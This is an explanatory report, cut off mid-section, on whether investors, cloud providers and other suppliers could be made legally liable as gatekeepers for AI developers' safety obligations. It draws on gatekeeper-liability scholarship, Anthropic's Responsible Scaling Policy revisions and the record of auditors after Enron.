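# Investors and cloud partners as gatekeepers for AI developers' safety obligations

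## What is a gatekeeper, and who could be one for an AI developer?

In law, a gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by withholding support the wrongdoer needs. An auditor is a common example. A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an independent accountant has to certify the accounts in them. An accountant who finds that the company has invented part of its revenue can refuse to certify the accounts, but cannot fine or arrest anybody. Without the certification, the company cannot file the required report.

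Gatekeeper liability is legal responsibility for failing to use one's power to prevent someone else's wrong. Kraakman (1986) named it in the law article *Gatekeepers* and asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but could have prevented the wrong. The article's examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire workers without legal status.

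Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on others for money, chips, data centres and customers. If a developer skips its safety tests or releases a model against its own rules, a supplier of one of these might be able to stop it by refusing to keep supplying it. Whether the law should hold suppliers responsible if they continue anyway depends first on who they are and what safety obligations the developer has.

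### Neighbouring roles, and another meaning of the word

A whistleblower also acts against misconduct from close by, but does so by disclosing it, which leaves someone else to act on the disclosure. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main document on catastrophic risk, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company commits to investigating them and updating its board every quarter. An employee who uses this channel can start an inquiry but cannot hold back a model.

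A regulator has public power to issue orders and fines, whether or not the company wants anything from it. A gatekeeper can only withhold its own cooperation, though regulators often make that cooperation necessary, as the SEC's filing rules do by requiring an auditor's signature. An insurer promises to pay for harm after it happens, and influences conduct mainly through the price and terms of cover. It becomes a gatekeeper only where the customer may not operate without a policy, as with drivers in countries where car insurance is compulsory.

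Outside safety reviewers are less like auditors than they seem. When Anthropic's models cross a certain capability threshold and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information, the company must give outside experts a fuller version and let them publish their criticism. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on development and release, and they don't need the reviewers' approval. The reviewers are therefore not gatekeepers on the definition used here.

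Gatekeepers also differ in how much they depend on the company they check. *The New Gatekeepers*, a Virginia Law Review article on businesses that police other businesses, gives the example of a 2012 order in which the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign Facebook's two-yearly reports, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor. The article contrasts this with the "enforcer-firm", a large company that is a customer or crucial business partner of the firms it polices. One example is American Express, which had to monitor the debt collectors and call centres it used. A debt collector that loses American Express as a client loses income, and cannot retaliate by taking its business elsewhere. AI developers' partners do not fit neatly into either category. A cloud provider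 sells computing power to the developer, so it can lose a customer as an auditor can, but it may also own part of the developer and distribute its models.

The European Union uses "gatekeeper" in a different sense. Under its Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper is a very large digital platform, such as an app store or a search engine, that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission designates these platforms, and the Act addresses their market power by limiting how they may treat the businesses and users who rely on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet are designated as gatekeepers for some of their services, but this does not make them responsible for whether an AI developer tests its models.

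### Where a developer's safety obligations come from

A safety obligation is a duty to test, secure, report on or hold back a model. It can come from a statute, a contract or a promise the developer has published.

California's SB 53, a statute in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its own policy, named New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as other rules that require published frameworks. Congress has pending bills but has passed nothing equivalent.

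Contracts are harder to observe, because companies keep most of their terms private. One public example is from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. OpenAI gave them written undertakings, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to halt the release of a model. This is partly a regulatory settlement, but it is structured like a bargain, because OpenAI made promises in return for something it needed, to a party with an interest in enforcing them. An investor or a cloud provider could ask for a similar clause, and without one it has little to enforce. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's safety policy, but that is an internal check and gives the partner no rights.

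Developers' most visible obligations are the promises they publish. These mainly take the form of frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer describes the dangerous capabilities it looks for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says these frameworks provided a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

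A developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53 can face a penalty, so the line between promise and statute is somewhat blurred. But Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal compliance and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a promise that appears only in that policy is probably not enforceable under any statute.

### Why published promises are hard to enforce

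In 2023 the White House obtained eight safety commitments from leading AI companies, but it attached no penalties and set up no mechanism to check compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check compliance using documents that 16 companies had made public by the end of 2024. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

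A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. The companies had mostly not agreed to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep security arrangements quiet, so the figures may well understate what they do. But without that evidence, an outsider who wants to enforce such a promise cannot tell whether a company has kept it.

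A developer can change a promise even where the wording is clear and everyone can see what happened. Anthropic's original policy tied each level of model capability to a set of required safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

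Anthropic gave several reasons, one of which was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. This uncertainty made it difficult to persuade other companies and governments to act. Government action on safety had also been slow, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

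Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

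The last reason was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

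Some conditional commitments survived. Anthropic will still delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Outsiders cannot easily verify either condition, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. In an April update to the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other case, and in the version in force since July, it states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

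Observers disagree about whether the February change broke a promise. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider its commitments broken, and that some now give no weight to such commitments from any developer. The disagreement matters little for enforcement, because the policy gives no outsider a veto over changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

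An amendment to Anthropic's prospectus shows how this works in practice. On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company amended the document to state that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the point at which AI helps to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the filing, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected of future models, and published too little of its forecasting for readers to assess it. Meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plans, such as recording all critical development work and submitting its risk reports to outside review, but the stricter measures for the industry remain recommendations.

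Then, at the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is evidence that a developer may restrain itself even after giving up a promise to do so, though Anthropic still decides how long the delay lasts.

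### The candidates

In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It had in mind national regulation and, in the shorter term, auditors and standards bodies. The passage does not mention investors or cloud providers, although they already supply things a developer cannot do without.

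Lawyers who map the AI industry have given more attention to computing than to funding. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the points where legislation could intervene into seven stages, from chip makers and cloud providers to end users. None is devoted to investors or to the banks that sell a developer's shares, but the table below includes both.

| Candidate | Examples | Support it could withhold |
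|---|---|---|
| Venture and institutional investors | Venture capital firms, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds | New money in the next funding round, or later instalments of an investment that depends on conditions |
| Strategic partners | Amazon and Google for Anthropic; Microsoft for OpenAI | Further investment, purchases, and a place for the developer's models in the partner's own products and sales channels |
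| Cloud providers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | The computing power that trains new models and runs existing ones |
| Chip suppliers that lend | Nvidia, where it also finances its customers | New chips, and the loans, leases or guarantees that help pay for them |
| Share underwriters | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley for Anthropic | Their agreement to buy and resell the shares, and their names on the prospectus |

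One company can appear in several rows. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells access to its models, so it has several things it could refuse to provide. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that began its share sale. A partner without a vote may still be able to withhold what Anthropic needs to carry out a decision.

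The list also fits some developers better than others. Google trains its Gemini models on its own computers and pays for them largely out of its own revenue, so no outside cloud provider or venture investor can refuse it support. Independent developers are more exposed to refusal, and the timing depends on the type of support. An underwriter can refuse before a share sale, and an investor can refuse before each new funding round. A cloud provider could in principle interrupt its service at any time, subject to its contract.

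## When does making a third party liable prevent harm?

An investor or cloud provider that could stop a developer by refusing support may have no reason to refuse. The law can create one by making this gatekeeper pay when the developer causes harm, but that does not always prevent the harm. The gatekeeper may not notice the problem, the developer may get support elsewhere, or the gatekeeper may drop careful clients along with dangerous ones. Legal scholars developed most of the theory for auditors, underwriters and lawyers, and much of it involves comparing what a gatekeeper earns from a client with what it could lose.

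### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman proposed four conditions for imposing gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to internet companies. In plainer words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Potential gatekeepers have too little private incentive to stop it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
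4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

The obvious way to prevent harm is to punish whoever causes it. Huang's dissertation chapter *Gatekeepers as Precaution Takers* gives several reasons why a state cannot simply keep raising the penalty. Prison and other non-monetary sanctions are expensive, and a state that punishes every offence with the maximum has no harsher penalty left to deter worse ones. Some wrongdoers are also judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause.

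Suppose a company worth $10bn is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $200bn of harm. The expected harm is $2bn, but the company can lose at most $10bn, so its expected loss is $100m. It will go ahead for any gain above $100m, and a larger fine would not change its decision. The state could try to catch dangerous projects earlier, but detection costs money. Huang argues for gatekeepers because somebody already close to the wrongdoer may detect the problem sooner and more cheaply.

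Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, considers the case for third-party liability hard to prove. Companies and their managers are already liable for their own wrongs, so making a third party liable too is worthwhile only if holding both liable deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Whether it does depends on many facts that a legislature usually doesn't have.

Liability adds little if suppliers already have good commercial reasons to police their clients. American courts and legislatures assumed that online platforms had such reasons to police their users, and feared that liability would slow innovation. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, call the assumption about market incentives speculation and argue that economics offers a way to hold platforms accountable while keeping their benefits.

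A third party can't reliably prevent harm just by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, because the wrongdoer may be able to get it elsewhere. Facebook, for example, could hire a different auditor.

Kraakman also considered the burdens on innocent people, such as friction between a gatekeeper and its honest clients. These burdens depend on the kind of policing. Kraakman calls a gatekeeper a "bouncer" if it turns people away on simple grounds, and a "chaperone" if it watches a client over a long relationship and tries to influence what it does. A cloud provider would be a bouncer if it refused customers on a government list, but a chaperone if it had to judge whether a developer's safety tests were good enough, which would require staff who understood the tests. Enforcer-firms such as American Express are closer to chaperones, and according to *The New Gatekeepers*, their contracts must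 reserve a right to inspect the businesses they police.

### Reputation, and the large client

In the literature, a gatekeeper's main private incentive is reputation. Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman argued in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984) that investors cannot cheaply check what a company tells them, so the company hires an intermediary they already trust. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, made reputation part of the definition of a gatekeeper. He described gatekeepers as intermediaries who verify and certify information for investors and pledge their professional reputations in doing so (quoted in Cunningham, *Beyond Liability*, 2007).

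Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, illustrates the theory that a gatekeeper that deals repeatedly with the same market will police its clients without any threat of liability. In the example, a buyer who does not trust the seller of a $50 security will pay $50 if a trusted gatekeeper vouches for the value. If the gatekeeper vouches for $50 when the security is worth $25, the buyer loses $25 and is less likely to believe the gatekeeper next time. A company may sell shares only once or twice, but an investment bank sells them for many companies and needs buyers to keep believing it. Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, similarly argues that contracts alone should give certifiers adequate incentives in many situations, though markets may fail.

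Partnoy asks why scholars who doubt that concern for reputation keeps a company honest should expect it to keep a gatekeeper honest, since both want to maximise profit. A gatekeeper can earn fees and future business by issuing a false certificate, and it will weigh that gain against the reputation it expects to lose.

A certifier has more reason to refuse a bad client when the client is small. Suppose a certifier's total future business is worth $1,000m in profit, and approving a bad client carries a 30% chance of exposure, which would destroy half of its business with everyone else. If the client is worth $10m, the certifier risks an expected loss of about $149m to keep $10m, so it should refuse. If the client is worth $400m, the remaining business is worth $600m and the expected loss is $90m. The certifier then does better by approving the client, even though it deals with the market repeatedly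 and cares about its reputation.

The pressure may be worse inside the firm because, as Cunningham notes, an audit partner's incentives can differ from the firm's. A partner who depends on one client may lose more from refusing it than the firm would. A firm that also sells the client other services has more to lose by refusing it. Partnoy adds that regulation can protect a gatekeeper from the consequences of a poor reputation, because companies must buy a legally required certificate even when investors no longer think it means much.

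Clients may also prefer a lenient gatekeeper. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), an article about the outside experts companies hire to improve their legal compliance, finds that it is convenient for these experts to raise expectations while going easy on the clients who pay them. Prosecutors may be more lenient with a company that hired an expert, so the company has a reason to buy the advice whether or not it works. *Intermediaries Revisited* observes that established certifiers have repeatedly faced allegations of laxity and self-dealing, including over the rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis, even though reputation should, in theory, make them almost infallible.

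### How the standard of liability changes behaviour

Where reputation is too weak an incentive, a legislature can add liability, but it must decide what a victim has to prove. Under strict liability, the gatekeeper pays for harm the client causes, however careful the gatekeeper was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a knowledge-based rule, it pays only if it knew about the client's misconduct or, sometimes, if it had reason to know.

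Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper will pay for a check whenever the check costs less than the liability it expects to avoid, and it can also decide that a type of client is not worth serving. A court doesn't have to decide what would have counted as a good check. But the gatekeeper also pays for harm that no reasonable check could have found, so it either raises its prices or leaves the business.

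A negligence rule limits that burden. A gatekeeper that has taken the care a court would expect is not liable, and the victim bears any loss the wrongdoer cannot pay for. This works well if the court knows how much care is worthwhile. Huang, discussing precautions such as guard dogs and traps, argues that courts often lack the information to set the right level of care, and that setting it wrong can lead to too much precaution or too little. Courts would have the same difficulty with safety testing for a new technology, where they have less past practice to use for comparison.

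Securities law often applies a negligence standard through a due diligence defence, which lets a gatekeeper escape liability by proving that it investigated reasonably. Partnoy complains that banks and law firms then spend heavily on work designed to secure the defence, and that both sides spend more arguing about it afterwards. Lawyers investigate for long hours but give opinions so narrow that investors learn little from them.

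Strict liability and negligence sometimes lead to the same behaviour. *Platform Safety* (Hua and Spier, 2023) models a platform that can take costly precautions its users cannot see. When the platform charges users a positive price, both standards lead it to take efficient precautions. This result is for a platform protecting its own consumers, so it applies only partly to a supplier whose client may harm strangers.

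Knowledge-based liability burdens gatekeepers least, but it gives them a reason not to look for wrongdoing. Two American defamation cases show this. In 1991, a court ruled for CompuServe, an online service that carried an allegedly defamatory newsletter, because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. According to Zittrain, the court was mistaken about the facts, because CompuServe could screen uploads. In 1995, another court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, which exposed it to greater liability. Prodigy had presented itself as a family service and screened its message boards for objectionable material. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might become more passive to avoid liability in future. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996.

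Professionals have responded to liability in much the same way. According to Cunningham, auditors have long resisted responsibility for detecting fraud, and lawyers have resisted investigating companies that are about to sell shares. Both fear that showing they can do a task will make them liable for failing at it. A cloud provider that built a good system for detecting unsafe training could likewise face more liability than one that built nothing. Cunningham proposes paying gatekeepers rewards for doing the work well, because the threat of liability alone discourages them from offering it.

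Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels suggested another way to deal with deliberate ignorance, adapted from anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to tell a regulator as soon as they suspected misconduct, and those that did would be immune from later lawsuits as long as they acted in good faith. Suspicion is harder to avoid than knowledge, and it usually comes earlier, before the gatekeeper has become too attached to the client.

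Tuch tests the proposal on an underwriter that reports its suspicions about a company whose shares it is selling. If courts interpret the immunity narrowly, the report could hurt the underwriter by proving that it saw warning signs and should have investigated further. If they interpret it broadly, the underwriter can report its suspicions and stop investigating. Tuch still supports the proposal, but a legislature would have to define the immunity carefully.

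### Stricter liability with a limit

Coffee and Partnoy both wanted to hold gatekeepers liable without a dispute over whether they had taken reasonable care, and without exposing them to unlimited claims. Partnoy would make a gatekeeper strictly liable for a share of what the client pays in damages or settlements for securities fraud. The gatekeeper would negotiate the percentage in advance and disclose it. The law would set a minimum, perhaps 1% to 5% or the amount of the gatekeeper's fee. Each gatekeeper would be liable only for its own part of the work, so a lawyer would not generally pay for errors in the audited accounts.

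Coffee's 2004 proposal would make the gatekeeper an insurer up to a cap, set at a multiple of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the client.

Suppose a client pays $2bn to settle a fraud claim. Under Partnoy's scheme, an auditor that had agreed to 10% would owe $200m. Under Coffee's, an auditor that had never earned more than $30m a year from the client would owe at most $300m if the multiple were ten. Coffee's cap helps with the problem of the large client because it rises with the client's importance to the auditor. If a client pays ten times as much in fees, the cap is ten times as high.

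Partnoy's percentage applies to what the client actually pays, so it works poorly for judgment-proof clients. If a client causes $50bn of harm, pays $2bn and goes bankrupt, an auditor with a 10% share owes $200m, whereas a tenth of the harm would be $5bn. Partnoy designed the scheme for securities fraud, where companies often pay settlements, but a gatekeeper is most useful when the wrongdoer cannot pay.

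### How liability can drive away careful clients

Strict liability can also change who buys the service. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) starts from the fact that gatekeepers raise their prices to cover the liability they expect. If a gatekeeper cannot tell which clients are dangerous, it has to charge all of them more, and the higher price may drive away careful clients before dangerous ones.

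Suppose a supplier has ten clients, one of which will cause $1,000m of harm. The supplier cannot tell which one it is, so strict liability adds $100m to each client's price. Of the nine careful clients, four would pay up to $80m extra, three up to $150m, and two up to $300m. The first four therefore leave. The supplier then has to spread the same liability over six clients, which raises the extra charge to $167m, more than the next three would pay.

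| Clients remaining | Extra charge for each | Careful clients who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 9 careful, 1 dangerous | $100m | 4, who would pay up to $80m extra |
| 5 careful, 1 dangerous | $167m | 3, who would pay up to $150m extra |
| 2 careful, 1 dangerous | $333m | 2, who would pay up to $300m extra |
| 1 dangerous | $1,000m | None left |

The dangerous client will stay and pay the final $1,000m if it expects to gain more than that from its misconduct. In that case, the rule has driven out every client except the one it was meant to stop. If the dangerous client leaves, the rule has prevented $1,000m of harm, but the nine careful clients have together lost a service worth $1,370m more to them than they used to pay for it, so the rule costs more than it saves.

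The result changes if the supplier can tell its clients apart. If a check costs $5m per client and always identifies the dangerous one, the supplier spends $50m, refuses that client and adds about $6m to the price for each of the other nine, who all stay. Even a check that missed the dangerous client one time in ten would add only about $17m to each price, provided it never rejected a careful client by mistake. Hamdani therefore treats monitoring as the main benefit of liability, to be weighed against liability's effect on prices. In an earlier article on online services, which Zittrain cites, Hamdani argued that strict liability would deter too much.

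A supplier that negotiates individually with a few customers can check them more easily than one with thousands. An investor deciding whether to put several billion dollars into one developer can examine that developer and set terms for it alone. A cloud provider renting small amounts of computing power to strangers has less information about each, and a detailed check may cost more than the profit from the sale.

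### When refusing support is worth the cost

A gatekeeper that has found a problem must still decide whether to act. If gatekeepers try to maximise profit, as Partnoy assumes, this decision follows a break-even rule. P is the profit the gatekeeper gives up by withholding support, and L is the liability it would bear if the harm occurred. The chance of harm is p₁ if the gatekeeper continues its support and p₀ if it doesn't.

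Continuing brings in the profit and an expected liability of p₁ × L. Withholding brings in no profit and leaves an expected liability of p₀ × L, assuming that the gatekeeper's earlier support keeps it liable. It does better by withholding when:

**L × (p₁ − p₀) > P**

A supplier should refuse a client if the liability times the reduction in the chance of harm exceeds the lost profit. Suppose a supplier would make a $500m profit from a contract and owe $10bn if the client caused a disaster. If refusing would cut the chance of disaster from 8% to 2%, it would save the supplier an expected $600m, so the supplier should refuse. If the client could easily find another supplier, refusing might only cut the chance from 8% to 7%. The expected saving would then be $100m, and the supplier would keep the contract.

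This is why Kraakman's condition includes the wrongdoer's market alternatives. A supplier that is easy to replace will act only if its liability is much larger, more than $50bn in the second case. Imposing the same liability on all competing suppliers can help, because if one refuses a client for good reason, the others may refuse it too. The client could still turn to suppliers in a country without the rule.

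The result also depends on whether a supplier stays liable after it leaves. If leaving ends its liability completely, the supplier weighs its profit against the $800m in expected liability it saves by avoiding the whole 8% chance of disaster. It saves this amount even if the client goes straight to a competitor and the refusal prevents nothing. This rule makes suppliers quicker to refuse, but some will protect themselves without reducing the risk to anyone else.

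The same calculation determines how much a supplier will spend on checking for problems. In the example where refusal saves $600m and costs $500m, finding the problem is worth $100m to the supplier. If one client in ten has such a problem, and the supplier would otherwise serve them all, it will spend up to $10m on checking each client. A more expensive check might still be worthwhile for the public, but the supplier would not pay for it.

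L must also reflect the chance that nobody traces the harm. Huang shows that a lower chance of detection can make gatekeepers less careful even when the wrongdoer's expected punishment stays the same. Suppose the state catches half of all wrongdoers and fines them $20m each, or catches one in ten and fines them $100m each. The expected fine is $10m either way. But a gatekeeper that must pay $30m whenever the state catches its client expects to pay $15m under the first policy and only $3m under the second. Heavy penalties with little inspection therefore give it less reason to stop a client. For a gatekeeper whose only duty is to report, Huang finds the effect ambiguous, because heavier penalties also make wrongdoers fear its reports more.

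### When several gatekeepers rely on each other

Most large transactions involve several gatekeepers. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) points out that earlier theory mostly assumed either a single gatekeeper or several that could each prevent fraud alone. In practice, one firm's ability to catch a problem often depends on what the others do.

Suppose a client has a 10% chance of causing harm for which its suppliers would owe $100m in total. A check costs $8m and catches 90% of such problems. A single supplier would save an expected $9m by checking, so it would check. If two suppliers split the liability equally, each would save only $4.5m by checking, so neither would check, even though one check would save them more in total than it costs.

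Making each supplier liable for the full $100m may not solve this. If one is already checking, a second check saves only another $0.9m, so each would prefer to leave the work to the other. Neither will check if each assumes the other is doing it.

Tuch compares gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, people whose separate acts together cause one injury, and recommends reforms that would compel them to cooperate. Cooperation matters even more when each gatekeeper has only part of the evidence. An investor might know that a developer has promised three months of testing before a release, while its cloud provider might know that customers are already using the model. These facts are suspicious only when combined. In the 2017 article, Tuch suggests extending the Gadinis and Mangels proposal to encourage gatekeepers to share information with each other, because a duty to report suspicions doesn't help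 if no gatekeeper has enough information to become suspicious.

### When the gatekeeper cannot pay either

The break-even rule assumes that the gatekeeper can pay L. If its assets are smaller, it weighs the lost profit against the risk to those assets alone. Suppose that withholding support would cost a supplier $1bn in profit and cut the chance of a $200bn disaster by one percentage point. Refusing would avoid $2bn in expected harm, so full liability should make the supplier refuse. But if it has only $50bn in assets, refusing reduces its own expected loss by just $500m, so it does better by continuing. A court judgment for $200bn would deter it no more than one for $50bn. Refusing would become worthwhile only if its assets exceeded $100bn.

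A gatekeeper can also limit its exposure deliberately. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds incomplete the common belief that a firm can escape liability for others' wrongs by outsourcing risky work or placing it in a subsidiary. A client can also promise to reimburse the gatekeeper. Partnoy reports that companies selling shares generally do this for their underwriters, so the underwriters pay little in securities fraud damages. The promise is worth little, however, if a disaster bankrupts the client.

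The liability caps that Coffee and Partnoy proposed would also weaken the incentive to prevent rare disasters. A $300m cap may be enough to make an auditor careful about a fraud that it has a good chance of stopping. But if a gatekeeper's precautions would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, they would save it only $3m in expected liability under the same cap. Raising the cap helps only until it reaches the value of the gatekeeper's assets, because the gatekeeper can't pay more than it has.

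Attaching liability to the broken safety obligation instead of the eventual disaster can reduce the problem. Suppose a supplier had to pay $2bn for knowingly continuing to serve a developer that had skipped a required test, and had a 60% chance of being caught. It would expect to lose $1.2bn by continuing, more than its $1bn profit, and it could afford the penalty. But because the penalty applies only if the supplier knows about the skipped test, it again gives the supplier a reason not to ask.

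## What does the record of auditors and rating agencies predict?

Auditors and credit rating agencies also have a reason not to look too closely, because the companies they check usually choose and pay them. They have worked under this conflict for decades while competition, liability and inspection changed, so researchers can compare their behaviour before and after those changes. A later default or corrected accounts can also show whether a rating or audit opinion was wrong, which is harder to establish for a claim about AI safety.

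### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, reported revenue of more than $100bn for 2000 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Accounting rules let a company leave such a partnership out of its accounts only if an independent investor had put in at least 3% of the partnership's assets. One important partnership, Chewco, failed this test. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it cut its past profits by nearly $600m.

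Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved Enron's accounts every year. In February 2001, its senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that the fees could reach $100m a year, and kept the client. An internal accounting specialist at Andersen had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and soon after the February discussion Andersen took the specialist off Enron matters as a result. Andersen staff destroyed documents that autumn as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies long before.

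Concern for reputation should have prevented this. Enron paid Andersen $52m in 2000, about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9bn, and no firm should risk its whole business for a client that small. But the partner in charge of the audit had much more to lose if Enron left, because it was his main client. Cunningham noted this conflict between partner and firm.

But auditing seems to have worsened at many companies in the late 1990s, which one badly placed partner can't explain. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* (2002) cites counts showing that from 1990 to 1997, an average of 49 companies a year had to correct their published earnings, compared with 150 in 1999 and 156 in 2000. Coffee considered three causes.

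An auditor that also sells consulting to a client is easier for that client to punish. A company that dismisses its auditor has to disclose the change, which may alarm investors, but it can cancel a consulting contract quietly. Enron fits this account, since $27m of the $52m it paid its auditor was for work other than the audit. Evidence from larger samples is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

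Weaker liability was another factor. The Supreme Court shortened the time limit for securities fraud suits in 1991, and in 1994 it ended private suits against those who only aid and abet such fraud. In 1995, Congress made fraud suits harder to start and limited many defendants to paying their own share of the damages. Public penalties were also small. In June 2001, Andersen paid the SEC $7m over its audits of another client, Waste Management. That was less than Enron paid Andersen in two months.

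The last was the stock market boom. Investors who are making money have little interest in a sceptical auditor, so a reputation for scepticism earns less. In October 2001, 16 of the 17 analysts who covered Enron still recommended buying its shares. Because the boom and the weaker liability rules overlapped, it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise in corrected accounts. The answer matters for policy because Congress could restore liability and still have no way to make investors value caution during a boom.

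### What inspections changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and created an oversight board that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. The audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea.

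Inspection seems to have driven out some weak auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left were lower quality than those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more likely than they had been to warn that a client might fail.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with others whose auditors it could not inspect because foreign governments refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may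 differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that inspecting auditors can improve their work even if clients continue to pay them.

### How ratings failed on mortgage securities

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but the agencies began charging the companies that issue bonds in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let investors share reports without paying. Meanwhile, regulators made ratings compulsory for many purposes. Some pension funds and insurers could hold only bonds above a certain grade, so issuers had to buy ratings and wanted high ones.

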